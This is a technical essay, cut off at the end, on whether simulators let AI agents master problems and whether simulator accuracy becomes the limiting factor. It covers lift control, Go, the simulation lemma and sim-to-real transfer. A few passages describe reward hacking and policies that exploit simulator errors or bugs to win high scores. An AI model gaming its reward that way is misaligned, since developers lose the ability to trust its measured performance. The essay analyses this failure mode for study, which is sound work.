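# Whether AI is solving the problems that can be fully simulated, and whether simulator accuracy becomes the bottleneck

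## The argument and its terms

A simulator is a program that takes a situation and an action and returns what happens next. It can be built from the rules of chess, for example, or from the equations of an aircraft's flight. AI researchers use simulators to train *agents*, which are systems that act. An agent tries actions in the simulator millions or billions of times and adjusts its behaviour according to how well they worked. Agents trained this way play Go better than any human.

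One argument in AI forecasting generalises from that record. It has four steps:

1. A simulator supplies unlimited practice.
2. Learning turns practice and computing power into skill.
3. So problems that have an exact, cheap simulator and an automatic score will fall to learning agents.
4. So the remaining difficulty is making accurate simulators of everything else.

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3 alone, despite its "so." Under premise 3, an exact simulator is enough; premise 4 adds that it is more or less necessary and that nothing else important is missing. The two premises can fail separately. A game with simple rules that AI could not master with any amount of practice would count against premise 3, however hard or easy simulators are to build. Premise 4 could be false even if premise 3 always held, for example because people cannot agree on what a good outcome is, or because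 agents learn from written records or the world itself without a simulator. Language models learned to translate mostly from human text, without a simulator of translation.

### A lift controller

In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto (1995) trained a controller for four lifts in a ten-storey building during the afternoon rush, when most people want to go down to the lobby. The building existed only as a program, which is the simulator. In it, a lift takes 1.45 seconds to pass a floor, and 7.19 seconds to brake, open and close its doors and speed up again. Passengers arrive at random, at rates that change every five minutes, and each needs between 0.6 and 6 seconds to get in or out.

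A situation consists of which buttons are lit, how long each call has waited, and each car's position and direction. Crites and Barto left each car one real choice, whether to stop at the next floor or continue past it. A car's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Training judges the policy by a number called the *reward*, which here is a penalty equal to the sum of the squared waiting times. Because of the squaring, one wait of a minute adds as much to the penalty as 36 waits of ten seconds, which discourages the controller from lowering the average wait by leaving one person stranded.

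*Reinforcement learning* is training a policy by trial and error against such a number. In this case a small neural network estimates $Q(x,a)$, the total future penalty if the car takes action $a$ in situation $x$, with distant penalties counting for less. The car usually takes the action with the lower estimate and sometimes, in order to explore, the other one. Suppose it acts at time $t_x$ and faces its next decision at time $t_y$, in situation $y$. Training then moves the old estimate towards

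$$\int_{t_x}^{t_y} e^{-\beta(\tau - t_x)}\, r_\tau \, d\tau \;+\; e^{-\beta(t_y - t_x)} \min_b Q(y,b)$$

Here $r_\tau$ is the rate at which the penalty accumulates at time $\tau$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily later penalties are discounted. The integral is the penalty actually incurred between the two decisions, and the rest is the network's estimate of the penalty after that. Training therefore moves each estimate towards a slightly later one that reflects a little more of what happened.

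After 60,000 simulated hours of practice, which took four days on a workstation of the time, the better of two versions had an average passenger wait of 14.7 seconds. The average was 21.4 seconds with a scheme like the one in many real lifts, and 15.1 seconds with the best rival, which used queue lengths that no real lift system could measure. A real building with one such rush hour a day would need 164 years to provide the same practice, which illustrates premise 1.

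### Practice without a complete list

The simulated building has $2^{18} \times 2^{40} \times 18^4$ possible situations, or about $3 \times 10^{22}$, counting only the buttons and the rough positions of the cars. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need almost a million years to check them all. The 60,000 hours of training contain 216 million seconds, so even if all four cars had made a decision every second, training would have covered fewer than one situation in thirty trillion.

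Unlimited sampling is therefore very different from exhaustive enumeration. A problem is *exhaustively simulable* if people fully know its rules and can run them from any situation as often as they like, even if nobody has computed every situation. In simulated traffic, the agent encounters the situations that tend to come up, and its network has to generalize from these to similar ones. Premise 2 depends on whether it generalizes well enough, which is an empirical question.

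The word "solved" can also mean different things. In the strict sense, a game is solved when somebody has proved the result of perfect play. Noughts and crosses is solved in this sense, because a complete list of positions shows that perfect play ends in a draw. *Superhuman* means only reliably better than the best humans. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is superhuman, but its victories don't prove that it plays perfectly. The claim for Crites and Barto's lift controller is weaker than either, because they did not know the best possible policy and could only rank theirs against rivals. In premise 3, "falling" requires only superhuman skill.

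### What the practice ground must offer

The argument applies to problems that have known rules, can be simulated quickly, can be restarted from any point, and can be scored automatically. Willison (2025) quotes a nearly identical list from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who says the environment must be resettable, efficient and "rewardable".

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) calls a simulator perfect when its output is in practice indistinguishable from real data, and puts the video game Space Invaders and the plasma in a fusion reactor in the same class. But people invented the rules of Space Invaders, so a copy of those rules is exact by definition, whereas plasma equations describe a physical system and could be wrong about it.

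The freedom to reset a simulator can have a lasting effect on what an agent learns. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White tested this in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy* (2026), using a toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. For the first two million steps, they restarted one agent from random positions, which can't be done with a real car on a real hill. That agent ended with a better policy than an agent without the random restarts, and kept its lead after they stopped.

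All four properties are not quite sufficient. A program can simulate a combination lock with twenty dials exactly, run it at enormous speed, reset it at will and score every attempt, but a learning agent will still do no better than guessing, because every wrong combination gets the same score. The undated essay *Reinforcement learning, deterministic chaos, and scaling simulation* supplies the missing condition that rewards must be frequent enough for the agent to come across them with a reasonable amount of exploration. Premise 3 omits this condition and is therefore false as stated.

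### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), puts the optimistic half of the argument in terms of checking instead of simulating. Many tasks are far easier to check than to do; a sudoku may take half an hour to fill in and a moment to verify. Wei's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

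- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the score tracks real quality closely;
- the score ranks solutions by degree, instead of only passing or failing them.

He expects any solvable problem that meets all five to be solved within a few years. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidates, tests them and builds on the best, has worked on this problem.

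Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is limited because, as Wei points out, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so there are few such tasks to compare against. The word "possible" also makes the law hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that an unsolved task was never solvable. The prediction is still testable because it has a deadline. Wei also notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples yields a graded score. This works for a set of a thousand mathematics problems but not for a single task such as opening one lock.

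He also treats being able to verify solutions as equivalent to being able to build an environment for reinforcement learning. That is right for sudoku but not in general, because a *verifier* scores a finished answer, while a simulator takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation. When an agent's only actions are writing down symbols, the next situation is trivial to work out (for example, the same grid with a 7 added), so a developer only has to build the verifier. The same is largely true of formal mathematics, where DeepMind's AlphaProof practised against a proof checker.

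To find a lift policy's waiting times, someone has to run it with passengers, because inspecting the network doesn't reveal them. A simulator plus a scoring rule also serves as a verifier, since one can run the policy and add up the penalties. A verifier alone would return only the total, without showing what each stop led to. Wei's example of a task that is hard to verify is a novel diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test because no program can predict its effect on the human body. A good enough simulator of bodies would make the task easy to verify, so in this case building the verifier means building the simulator, and Wei's law leads directly to premise 4.

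### Silver and Sutton's three eras

David Silver led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) describes an "era of simulation" in which agents mastered tasks that came with a simulator and a clear reward. Their examples are backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Stratego, the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo, turning a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, and cooling data centres. They add that AlphaZero kept improving with larger networks, more practice and longer thinking time, which is one of the most direct statements of premise 2 in the literature.

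The era of human data came next. Language models trained on text could handle a wider range of tasks than the game-playing agents, but in Silver and Sutton's view they lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expected an era of experience to begin soon, in which agents would regain that ability by learning from long streams of action in the real world.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" says the first era ended because its agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems, each with one precisely defined reward, to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. Simulator accuracy is only part of that gap, since even a perfect simulator of a school would leave open what a good education is. Two of the era's successes that the paper lists, the robot hand and the data centres, involve physical equipment, so physics alone cannot have stopped the agents.

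Silver and Sutton's remedy also differs from premise 4. They would have agents act in reality, take rewards from measured quantities such as exam results or heart rates, and keep correcting a *world model*, a simulator learned from data, rather than build better simulators first. This gives up the speed and the ability to restart at will that made the era of simulation work. Silver and Sutton accept this loss, noting that drug trials cannot be completed overnight, however good the AI that designed the drug.

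### Three uses of a simulator

Premise 4 is about accurate simulators, but not every simulator has to be accurate. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), by Nan Jiang, a reinforcement-learning researcher at the University of Illinois, distinguishes two kinds. A "digital twin" is a near replica of the real system, used to train the policy that will later run in that system. A "vibe simulator" is a crude program that takes little effort to build, used to test whether the whole procedure works, from collecting data to evaluating the result. Researchers discard the policy trained in a vibe simulator but keep the procedure, which they then use to learn from real data. Jiang came to this distinction after suggesting that a collaborator on a wireless-network project begin by building a simulator. The collaborator objected that modelling how the beams reflect would be a huge research project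 of its own, thinking that Jiang meant a digital twin when he meant a vibe simulator.

Vandergrift and colleagues draw a related distinction between solving a simulator and using one as a stand-in for deployment. By "solving" they mean finding the best policy one can, without proving that it is optimal. A researcher who wants the strongest Go player, or a faster way to multiply matrices, may run a thousand copies of the simulator at once, reset them at will and keep the best policy found. None of this is allowed when studying how an agent would learn in a real water-treatment plant, because there is only one plant and every mistake in it counts. The two aims get mixed up, as with Dreamer, an agent that learned to play Minecraft by practising in 64 copies of the game, while its developers suggested that the same ability might help robots learn in the real world. Vandergrift and colleagues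 also ran a method designed for many parallel copies on a small arcade game, first with 128 copies and then with one. With one copy, the method lost most of the speed it was known for.

| Use of the simulator | What people keep | How accurate it must be |
|---|---|---|
| It is the problem itself (Go, matrix multiplication) | The policy or the answer | Exact by definition |
| Digital twin of a real system | The policy | Very |
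| Rough stand-in for a real system | The method | Enough to show the main dynamics |

The evidence for premise 3 comes almost entirely from the top row, but premise 4 is about the middle row, so a record score in a benchmark simulator does not support it. Jiang offers some support for premise 4, based on a practitioner's impression rather than a count. He remarks that success is scarcest on problems where a digital twin looks out of reach for the foreseeable future, such as those involving human psychology or biology.

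### What premise 4 leaves open

*Simulator accuracy*, or fidelity, is how closely a simulator's outcomes match those of the real system. One can measure it by comparing predictions with recorded data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead evaluates simulators for reinforcement learning by how well policies trained in them perform in the real world. The two tests can give different results, since a lift simulator might get every boarding time slightly wrong and still produce a policy that makes the right stops. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in reality.

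Simulator accuracy is a problem in software as well as in physics. Developers have begun to use language models to simulate an agent's environment, generating the response to each of its actions, because this is cheaper than building a real environment. According to *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests such models against environments that actually run, this practice assumes that the models are accurate, an assumption that had received very little scrutiny.

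In a small test by Jeen, practice in a simulator made a large difference to the control of heating and cooling in only one of three buildings. One agent had ten simulated years of practice in each building, with its settings tuned to match. Another started with three hours of data from the building and no simulator. In two of the buildings, the second agent's yearly emissions came within 3% of the first's. In the third, an office block, the first agent emitted 16% less than an ordinary rule-based thermostat and the second emitted 9% more. All three buildings were simulations, and the first agent had trained in the same program that later tested it, so it faced no simulator error. Jeen writes that an expert can spend months making an accurate model of a real building.

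*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, offers a direct alternative to premise 4. It argues that the bottleneck is the variety of environments, and that more practice under one set of rules cannot replace practice under many. The lift controller, which had trained only on downward traffic, gives mild evidence for both sides. Crites and Barto made a small change by adding passengers going up in the same building. The controller still had the shortest average wait, 16.9 seconds against 17.9 for the best rival controller, but 1.4% of its passengers now waited over a minute, against 0.5% under that rival.

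Whether premise 4 describes a temporary obstacle or a permanent one is also unsettled, and Jeen contrasts two hypotheses that bear on the question. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is that the world will always be too large for an agent to simulate in full, and that more computing power does not help because it also produces cleverer agents that a simulator must then include. For example, a simulator can imitate a beginner at Go with little more than random moves, but it would have to run AlphaZero itself to simulate AlphaZero. Minyoung Huh and colleagues' "platonic representation hypothesis" is that large neural networks trained on different data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Jeen infers that agents trained in simulators built on such a model would carry their skills over to the real world. That inference is a long step, because two networks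 may represent a photograph of a lift in the same way without either being able to predict how long passengers will wait for it.

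## How simulator errors limit what an agent can learn

Every simulator of a physical system is wrong somewhere, so premise 4 depends on how much a given error reduces the agent's performance. The *simulation lemma* sets an upper limit on that reduction. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an agent that builds its own simulator from what it observes. They needed to know how much the agent had to observe before it could rely on that simulator.

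### The simulation lemma

A policy can run in both the real system and the simulator, with the same rule giving it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $g^t$, where the discount $g$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The policy's *value* is the expected total of these discounted rewards. The largest possible value is $1 + g + g^2 + \dots = 1/(1-g)$, which is 100 when $g = 0.99$. That discount suits tasks of about 100 steps, because it has the same effect as a 1% chance that the task ends at each step.

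The simulator's errors are differences between its probabilities for the next situation and the real system's, given the same current situation and action. The *total variation* between the two sets of probabilities is the share of probability that would have to be moved to turn one set into the other. If a real lift door jams once in a thousand closings and the simulated door never does, the total variation is 0.001. Suppose the total variation is at most $e$ for every situation and action.

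Write $V(s)$ for the policy's value in reality, starting from situation $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ for its value in the simulator. Each is the immediate reward plus $g$ times the expected value of the next situation. The immediate rewards are equal, so they cancel when one value is subtracted from the other:

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = g\sum_{s'} P(s')\,[V(s')-\hat V(s')] \;+\; g\sum_{s'} [P(s')-\hat P(s')]\,\hat V(s')$$

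Here $P(s')$ and $\hat P(s')$ are the real and simulated probabilities that $s'$ comes next. The first sum is the gap that remains from the next situation onwards. If $D$ is the largest gap from any starting point, this sum contributes at most $gD$. The second sum is the new error made on this step. It misplaces at most $e$ of the probability, and moving that much from the worst situation to the best changes the value by at most $e/(1-g)$. So $D \le gD + ge/(1-g)$, which rearranges to

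$$D \le \frac{g\,e}{(1-g)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-g)$ arises because a single wrong step can reduce all later reward, and the other because an error can occur at every step.

A developer usually wants to pick the policy that scores best in the simulator and use it in reality. The simulator may overestimate that policy's value by up to $D$ and underestimate the value of the policy that is best in reality by up to $D$. Since the chosen policy scored at least as well in the simulator, it can be worse in reality by at most $2D$.

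With $g = 0.99$ and $e = 0.001$, the gap $D$ is at most 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss from choosing in the simulator is at most 19.8. With $e = 0.01$, the limit on the gap is 99, nearly the whole scale, and the limit on the loss is 198, which is more than the scale allows anyway. The limits are even weaker for longer tasks. With $g = 0.999$, which suits tasks of about 1,000 steps, even $e = 0.001$ allows a gap of 999 out of a possible 1,000.

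Errors in the reward affect the value much less in this calculation. If the simulator's reward is wrong by 0.001 on every step, the value is wrong by at most 0.1 when $g = 0.99$, because each error affects only its own step. Reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, involves far larger errors.

### How bad the worst case is

These limits describe a worst case. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out exactly how bad it can be. The usual proof counts a fresh $e$ of misplaced probability at every step, so with $e = 0.01$ it has misplaced all of it after 100 steps and keeps on adding. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how far the real and simulated futures still overlap. At least a share $1-e$ of the overlap survives each step, so 37% is left after 100 steps. Their limit on the gap is

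$$\frac{1}{1-g} - \frac{1}{1-g(1-e)}$$

For $g = 0.99$, this gives 9.0 when $e = 0.001$ and 49.7 when $e = 0.01$. The improvement matters less for choosing a policy, because the loss can be twice as large, which is still 99 points out of 100 when $e = 0.01$.

Lobel and Parr also built an example that reaches their limit, so no general formula can do better. In one version, a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks permanently. The real machine breaks with probability 0.001 per step, but the simulated one never breaks, so the machine's value is 100 in the simulator and 91 in reality. The errors in this example are all in the same direction, and the agent can't correct for them. In many real systems, errors partly cancel or the agent can correct for them, as a driver corrects for a gust of wind. But in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, even tiny errors grow.

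The lemma as stated also requires the simulator to be accurate everywhere, which is stricter than necessary. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* weights each error by how often the policy encounters it in reality. Suppose a simulator is exact except in one region, where $e$ is 0.1. For a policy that spends 1% of its time in that region, the limit on the gap is 9.9, the same as for an error of 0.001 everywhere. For a policy that spends all its time there, the lemma guarantees nothing. Because training changes the policy, a simulator that is accurate for the policy at first can become useless for it later.

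### Why stronger search finds the errors

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate policies in a simulator and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates' true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds a random error to each score, also with a standard deviation of 1. The winning score will be about 4.6 on average, but the winner's true quality will be only about 2.3. Picking the highest score favors policies with large errors in their favor as well as good policies, and because error and quality vary equally, each accounts for half the winning score on average.

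| Candidates | Winning score, noisy simulator | Winner's true quality, noisy simulator | Winner's true quality, exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

With the noisy simulator, the developer would need about 250,000 candidates to match what an exact one achieves with 1,000.

James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the "optimizer's curse". *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average disappointment at about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates even with only three options, and about 2 with thirty. The essay's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the example above, halving every score would lead the developer to expect 2.3 and get 2.3. The same candidate would still win, so the remedy removes the disappointment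 without improving the policy. Shrinking changes the winner only if some scores are known to be less reliable than others. Some reinforcement-learning methods take such differences into account by penalizing policies that go where the simulator's builders had little data.

Simulator accuracy is the *bottleneck* on a task if effort spent on it would raise real-world performance more than the same effort spent on anything else, such as more practice, a better learning method or a better reward. In the table, at 1,000 candidates, an exact simulator would raise the winner's quality from 2.3 to 3.2, while a thousand times more search would raise it to 3.4. At a million candidates, an exact simulator would help more, raising quality to 4.9 compared with 4.3 for the extra search. So accuracy tends to become the bottleneck as the amount of search grows, as premise 4 predicts. The effort each improvement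 takes also matters, since a thousand times more search may be feasible where no one knows how to build an exact simulator.

In the table more search always helps because extreme errors are as rare as extreme quality, but software bugs can make extreme errors more common. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it the maximum score whatever its quality. A search over 1,000 candidates has less than a one in ten chance of including such a candidate, and the winner's expected quality is still about 2.1. A search over a million will almost certainly include about a hundred of them. One of these will win, and its expected quality is zero, the same as that of a candidate picked at random.

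Reinforcement learning can have the same problem, even though it doesn't draw complete policies at random. It makes many small changes to a policy and keeps those that raise the simulated score, including any that do so only by exploiting an error in the simulator.

### Training across many simulators

*Domain randomization* is a way to make errors harder to exploit. Instead of training in one simulator, the developer varies its settings from run to run, for example the robot's mass, the floor's friction or the delay in its sensors. A trick that works only at one exact value of friction then stops paying. Liu, in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of lecture notes, writes the aim as an average. In slightly different symbols, it is

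$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[\,J(\pi, c)\,\big]$$

where $c$ is one combination of settings, $p(c)$ is how often the developer uses it in training, and $J(\pi, c)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects under those settings.

Training across varied simulated conditions can make an agent too cautious. Suppose a robot can either run, which earns 10 on a floor with good grip and 0 on a slippery floor, where it falls, or shuffle, which earns 6 on both. If half the training floors are slippery, running averages 5 and shuffling 6, so the robot learns to shuffle. On a real floor with good grip, it then earns 4 points less than a robot trained on that kind of floor. If only a tenth of the training floors are slippery, running averages 9, so the robot learns to run and will fall on any slippery floor. The outcome therefore depends on $p(c)$, the distribution of training conditions,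 which the developer has to guess. Liu notes that too narrow a range may exclude the real conditions, while too broad a range makes the policy overly conservative or imposes demands that no single policy can meet.

The method minimizes an average cost over uncertain settings, which makes it closer to "dual control", studied by engineers since the 1960s, than to robust control, which designs for the worst disturbance in a given range. Ben Recht (2026) makes the comparison to dual control in *Reticulating Splines*, a post from a graduate course on feedback and learning. The roboticist Guanya Shi calls the method "essentially, robust control" in his lecture slides, *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, but an average can look good even if the policy fails badly in rare cases, as the running robot does. Developers can move towards the worst case by having the simulator search for settings that make the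 robot fail, but that makes the policy even more cautious.

Recht also reports a lesson from robust control that applies to randomization. Engineers who vary each error independently in a system with many inputs and outputs can wrongly conclude that it is stable, because particular combinations of errors can make it unstable. Randomizing parameters also can't supply effects missing from the simulator, which Shi distinguishes from wrong parameters. A developer can randomize a drone's mass over any range, but no mass will produce turbulence if the simulator doesn't model turbulent air. Random pushes can only crudely stand in for a missing effect. A *residual model*, a correction fitted to the differences between predictions and real measurements, can supply some of what is missing.

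Much of the robot's caution comes from not knowing which floor it is on, so developers can reduce that caution by training the robot to work this out as it moves. They first train a "teacher" policy that is given the simulator's true settings, then train a "student" to imitate the teacher using only what the real robot can sense, such as the recent movements of its joints. The student can then shuffle if its feet have just slipped and run otherwise. This works only when the robot can learn enough about the floor before it falls.

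Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the humanoid-robot company Apptronik, write in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that heavy randomization has fallen out of practice because it leads to conservative behavior, and that teams now put more work into measuring the robot and matching the simulator to it. If they are right, practitioners tried to manage without an accurate simulator and then went back to improving its accuracy, which supports premise 4. But the change is incomplete, since Shi's examples of randomization include recent work on walking humanoids.

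### Simulators trained against their own exploiters

Domain randomization accepts that the simulator is wrong and makes the policy tolerate it. A different approach is to look for the errors that policies could exploit and correct those first. Christoph Dann, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri do this in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. Developers usually fit a learned simulator by minimizing its average prediction error on recorded data. Dann and colleagues would choose the simulator $\hat M$ that makes the largest error in any policy's value as small as possible:

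$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

where $M$ is the real system. Such a simulator can leave out whatever has no effect on any policy's reward, such as the static on a television in the background.

Nobody can check every policy, so they train one to do the searching. The method repeats three steps:

1. A neural network called the critic learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, and so to estimate how wrong the simulator is in each situation.
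2. A policy acts in the real system and earns reward for reaching situations where the critic finds large errors.
3. The simulator trains on the data this policy collects.

Dann and colleagues prove that the largest error in a policy's simulated value is at most a constant times the total simulator error that the best error-seeking policy can collect. This is only an upper bound, although they call it a duality. A policy can encounter many errors that cancel out or don't affect the reward, so the policy that collects the most error need not be the one whose value is most wrong. A related problem in practice is that a policy rewarded only for finding errors may spend its time on things like the chaotic movements of a robot that has already fallen over, so their working version also gives some reward for doing the task.

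Kearns and Singh's agent used a similar idea in 2002. It counts a situation as known once it has tried every action there often enough, and treats all other situations as a single unknown one. It then makes two plans with its partial simulator, one to earn as much reward as possible within the known situations and one to reach an unknown situation quickly. Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of these plans will either do nearly as well as possible or have a fair chance of reaching a situation the agent can learn from. But their upper limit on the number of steps this takes grows with the number of situations, and Crites and Barto's lift building has $3 \times 10^{22}$ of them. Dann and colleagues use neural networks, which can generalize from one situation to similar ones.

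In their first main experiment, Dann and colleagues fitted simulators of five moving bodies, from a pendulum to a running "half-cheetah" with six motors. The starting data contained few examples of the hardest moments, such as feet striking the ground. In these sensitive regions, where mistakes matter most, the new method cut prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with a conventional simulator. For the pendulum, the error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error, which is the usual measure, rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison favors the new method, though, because it could collect fresh data from the hard regions, while the conventional simulator had only the biased starting data. The method also became less reliable when it could give more extra weight to hard examples. On a hopping robot, the error in sensitive regions was 0.077 with a cap on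 that weight, 0.119 with a much looser cap, and 0.140 for the conventional simulator.

A second experiment was fairer and closer to what developers need. Both methods took a million steps in the target system and could choose what data to collect. The conventional method chose its data by pursuing reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. Policies from the new method's simulators performed close to the best possible on all four tasks, which included swinging up a pole on a cart and reaching with a two-jointed arm, while policies from the conventional simulators failed on three.

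So on these tasks, success depended on which errors were removed. But the "real" system was a physics simulator, MuJoCo, and the tasks were small. The method also runs a policy in the real system to look for situations where predictions fail, and some of those situations will break a real robot. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the real system can be sampled this way.

### Whether more accuracy always helps

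Recht doubts that anyone can say in general how accurate a simulator has to be. He describes a paper on self-driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of a car's motion did as well as a more detailed one that included the forces on the car. He thinks a model has to be "perfect in exactly the right places", and that it is usually impossible to know in advance where those are.

Suppose a robot's lean at the next moment is $ax + bu$, where $x$ is its lean now, $u$ is the push from its motors, and $a$ and $b$ are unknown. While engineers record its movements, the robot's built-in controller pushes back with $u = -0.5x$, and the lean shrinks to 70% of its size at each step. A simulator with $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$ and one with $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.5$ both fit this record perfectly, and both would fit more data of the same kind equally well.

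Whether the difference matters depends on the policy. If a new policy pushes back harder, with $u = -x$, each step shrinks the lean to 20% of its previous size in the first simulator and 45% in the second, so the robot is soon upright in both. If a policy saves energy by pushing with only $u = -0.1x$, the lean grows by 10% per step in the first simulator and shrinks by 10% in the second. An agent trained in the second simulator with a penalty for using energy could learn the gentle push, and the real robot would then fall over if the first simulator is the right one. Engineers could find out which simulator is right by switching off the built-in controller, but, as Recht points out, they keep an expensive robot's controllers on to protect the robot and the people near it.

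This counts against a simple reading of premise 4, in which developers make a simulator more and more accurate until policies transfer. A simulator can match every recording and still be wrong for the next policy, while a less accurate one may be good enough if the policy corrects its mistakes quickly. According to Recht, robot developers deploy a policy, see what goes wrong, add the missing effect to the simulator and try again. Because they learn what the simulator is missing one failure at a time, this method suits tasks where failures have minor consequences.

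Morgenstein and colleagues argue that a more realistic simulator can also make learning harder. A robot learning to walk usually starts by aiming its joints at random positions. In a light robot this produces a rapid stutter, which soon turns into small steps. A heavy robot needs stiffer motor control to hold itself up, so its motors must push harder for each degree a joint is out of place. The required stiffness grows with mass times height. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass increases 8-fold and the required stiffness 16-fold, but the torque of its motors, which depends on their volume, increases only 8-fold. The motors therefore reach their limit when a joint is half as far from its target. In an accurate simulator of a large humanoid, random targets keep the motors at their limits and the robot learns very slowly. Developers can make learning easier by setting the stiffness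 too low, but then the policy transfers badly to the real robot.

One approach uses two simulators. Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, first learned to walk in a simplified simulator with no joint friction, delays or torque limits. During that training, a second network learned to predict the robot's next posture. A new policy then trained in an accurate simulator, where it was rewarded for matching the predicted postures, and it ran on the real robot without further training.

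The argument is plausible, but the only evidence is this one robot, and Morgenstein and colleagues give no figures comparing its training with training in the accurate simulator alone. The obstacle they describe also comes from exploring with random joint targets, so a better exploration method might remove it. This obstacle resembles the combination lock, which an agent cannot learn to open even in an exact simulator, so it is a stronger objection to premise 3 than to premise 4. Apollo still needed the accurate simulator before it could walk in reality, and Morgenstein and colleagues credit the reliable transfer to the extensive measurements behind that simulator.

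## Go and other games with exact rules

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. A program that applies these rules is an exact simulator of Go. Games like this are the cleanest test of premise 3, because simulator error can't explain an agent's bad play.

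### How AlphaZero learned

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games to study. It learned by *self-play*, in which an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. Training repeats four steps:

1. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with a forecast of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).
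2. Before each move, a tree search explores 800 continuations, using the exact rules to work out every new position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried.
3. The program plays both sides of a whole game this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the winner better and to choose the moves that the search chose.

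Apart from a small penalty on large network weights, step 4 minimizes

$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is the actual result, $v$ is the forecast, $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to move $a$, and $p_a$ is the network's probability for that move. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's choices. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, the network improves by imitating it, and the next search then starts from a better guess.

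| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60, 0, 40 |

The short training times depended on a lot of hardware. Google used 5,000 of its specialised chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. A single chip would have needed about 19 years to generate the Go games. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need 2,400 years to play that many. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the search explored more than three trillion continuations, which is practical only with a simulator that takes almost no computation to run.

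Silver and colleagues used AlphaZero's method for several games but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that the chess network can't play Go well. Even within Go, 21 million games contain only about four billion of the roughly $10^{172}$ positions, so AlphaZero must generalize to positions it hasn't seen, as the lift controller did.

### What a proof of perfect play requires

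Proving that a game is a draw requires a strategy for each side that guarantees at least a draw. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) provides such a pair for chess on a five-by-five board, and both strategies are short enough for a person to check. A strategy must cover every move the opponent might make, but it needs only one reply to each. Othello has about $10^{58}$ possible games, so a strategy for one side would in the best case have to cover only about the square root of that number, $10^{29}$.

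Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw, after calculations that began in 1989. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved the same for Othello, which has about $10^{28}$ positions. Both proofs are valid because of huge searches through positions under the exact rules, not because of self-play learning. Go is far too large for this approach. Even the square root of its number of positions is $10^{86}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The developers of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, publish computed opening books for small boards. These books may be close to perfect on a seven-by-seven board, but nine by nine remains much harder.

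Poker needs a different standard, because luck decides individual hands. The usual measure is *exploitability*, which is how much a policy $\pi$ loses, compared with perfect play, against the opponent best suited to beat it:

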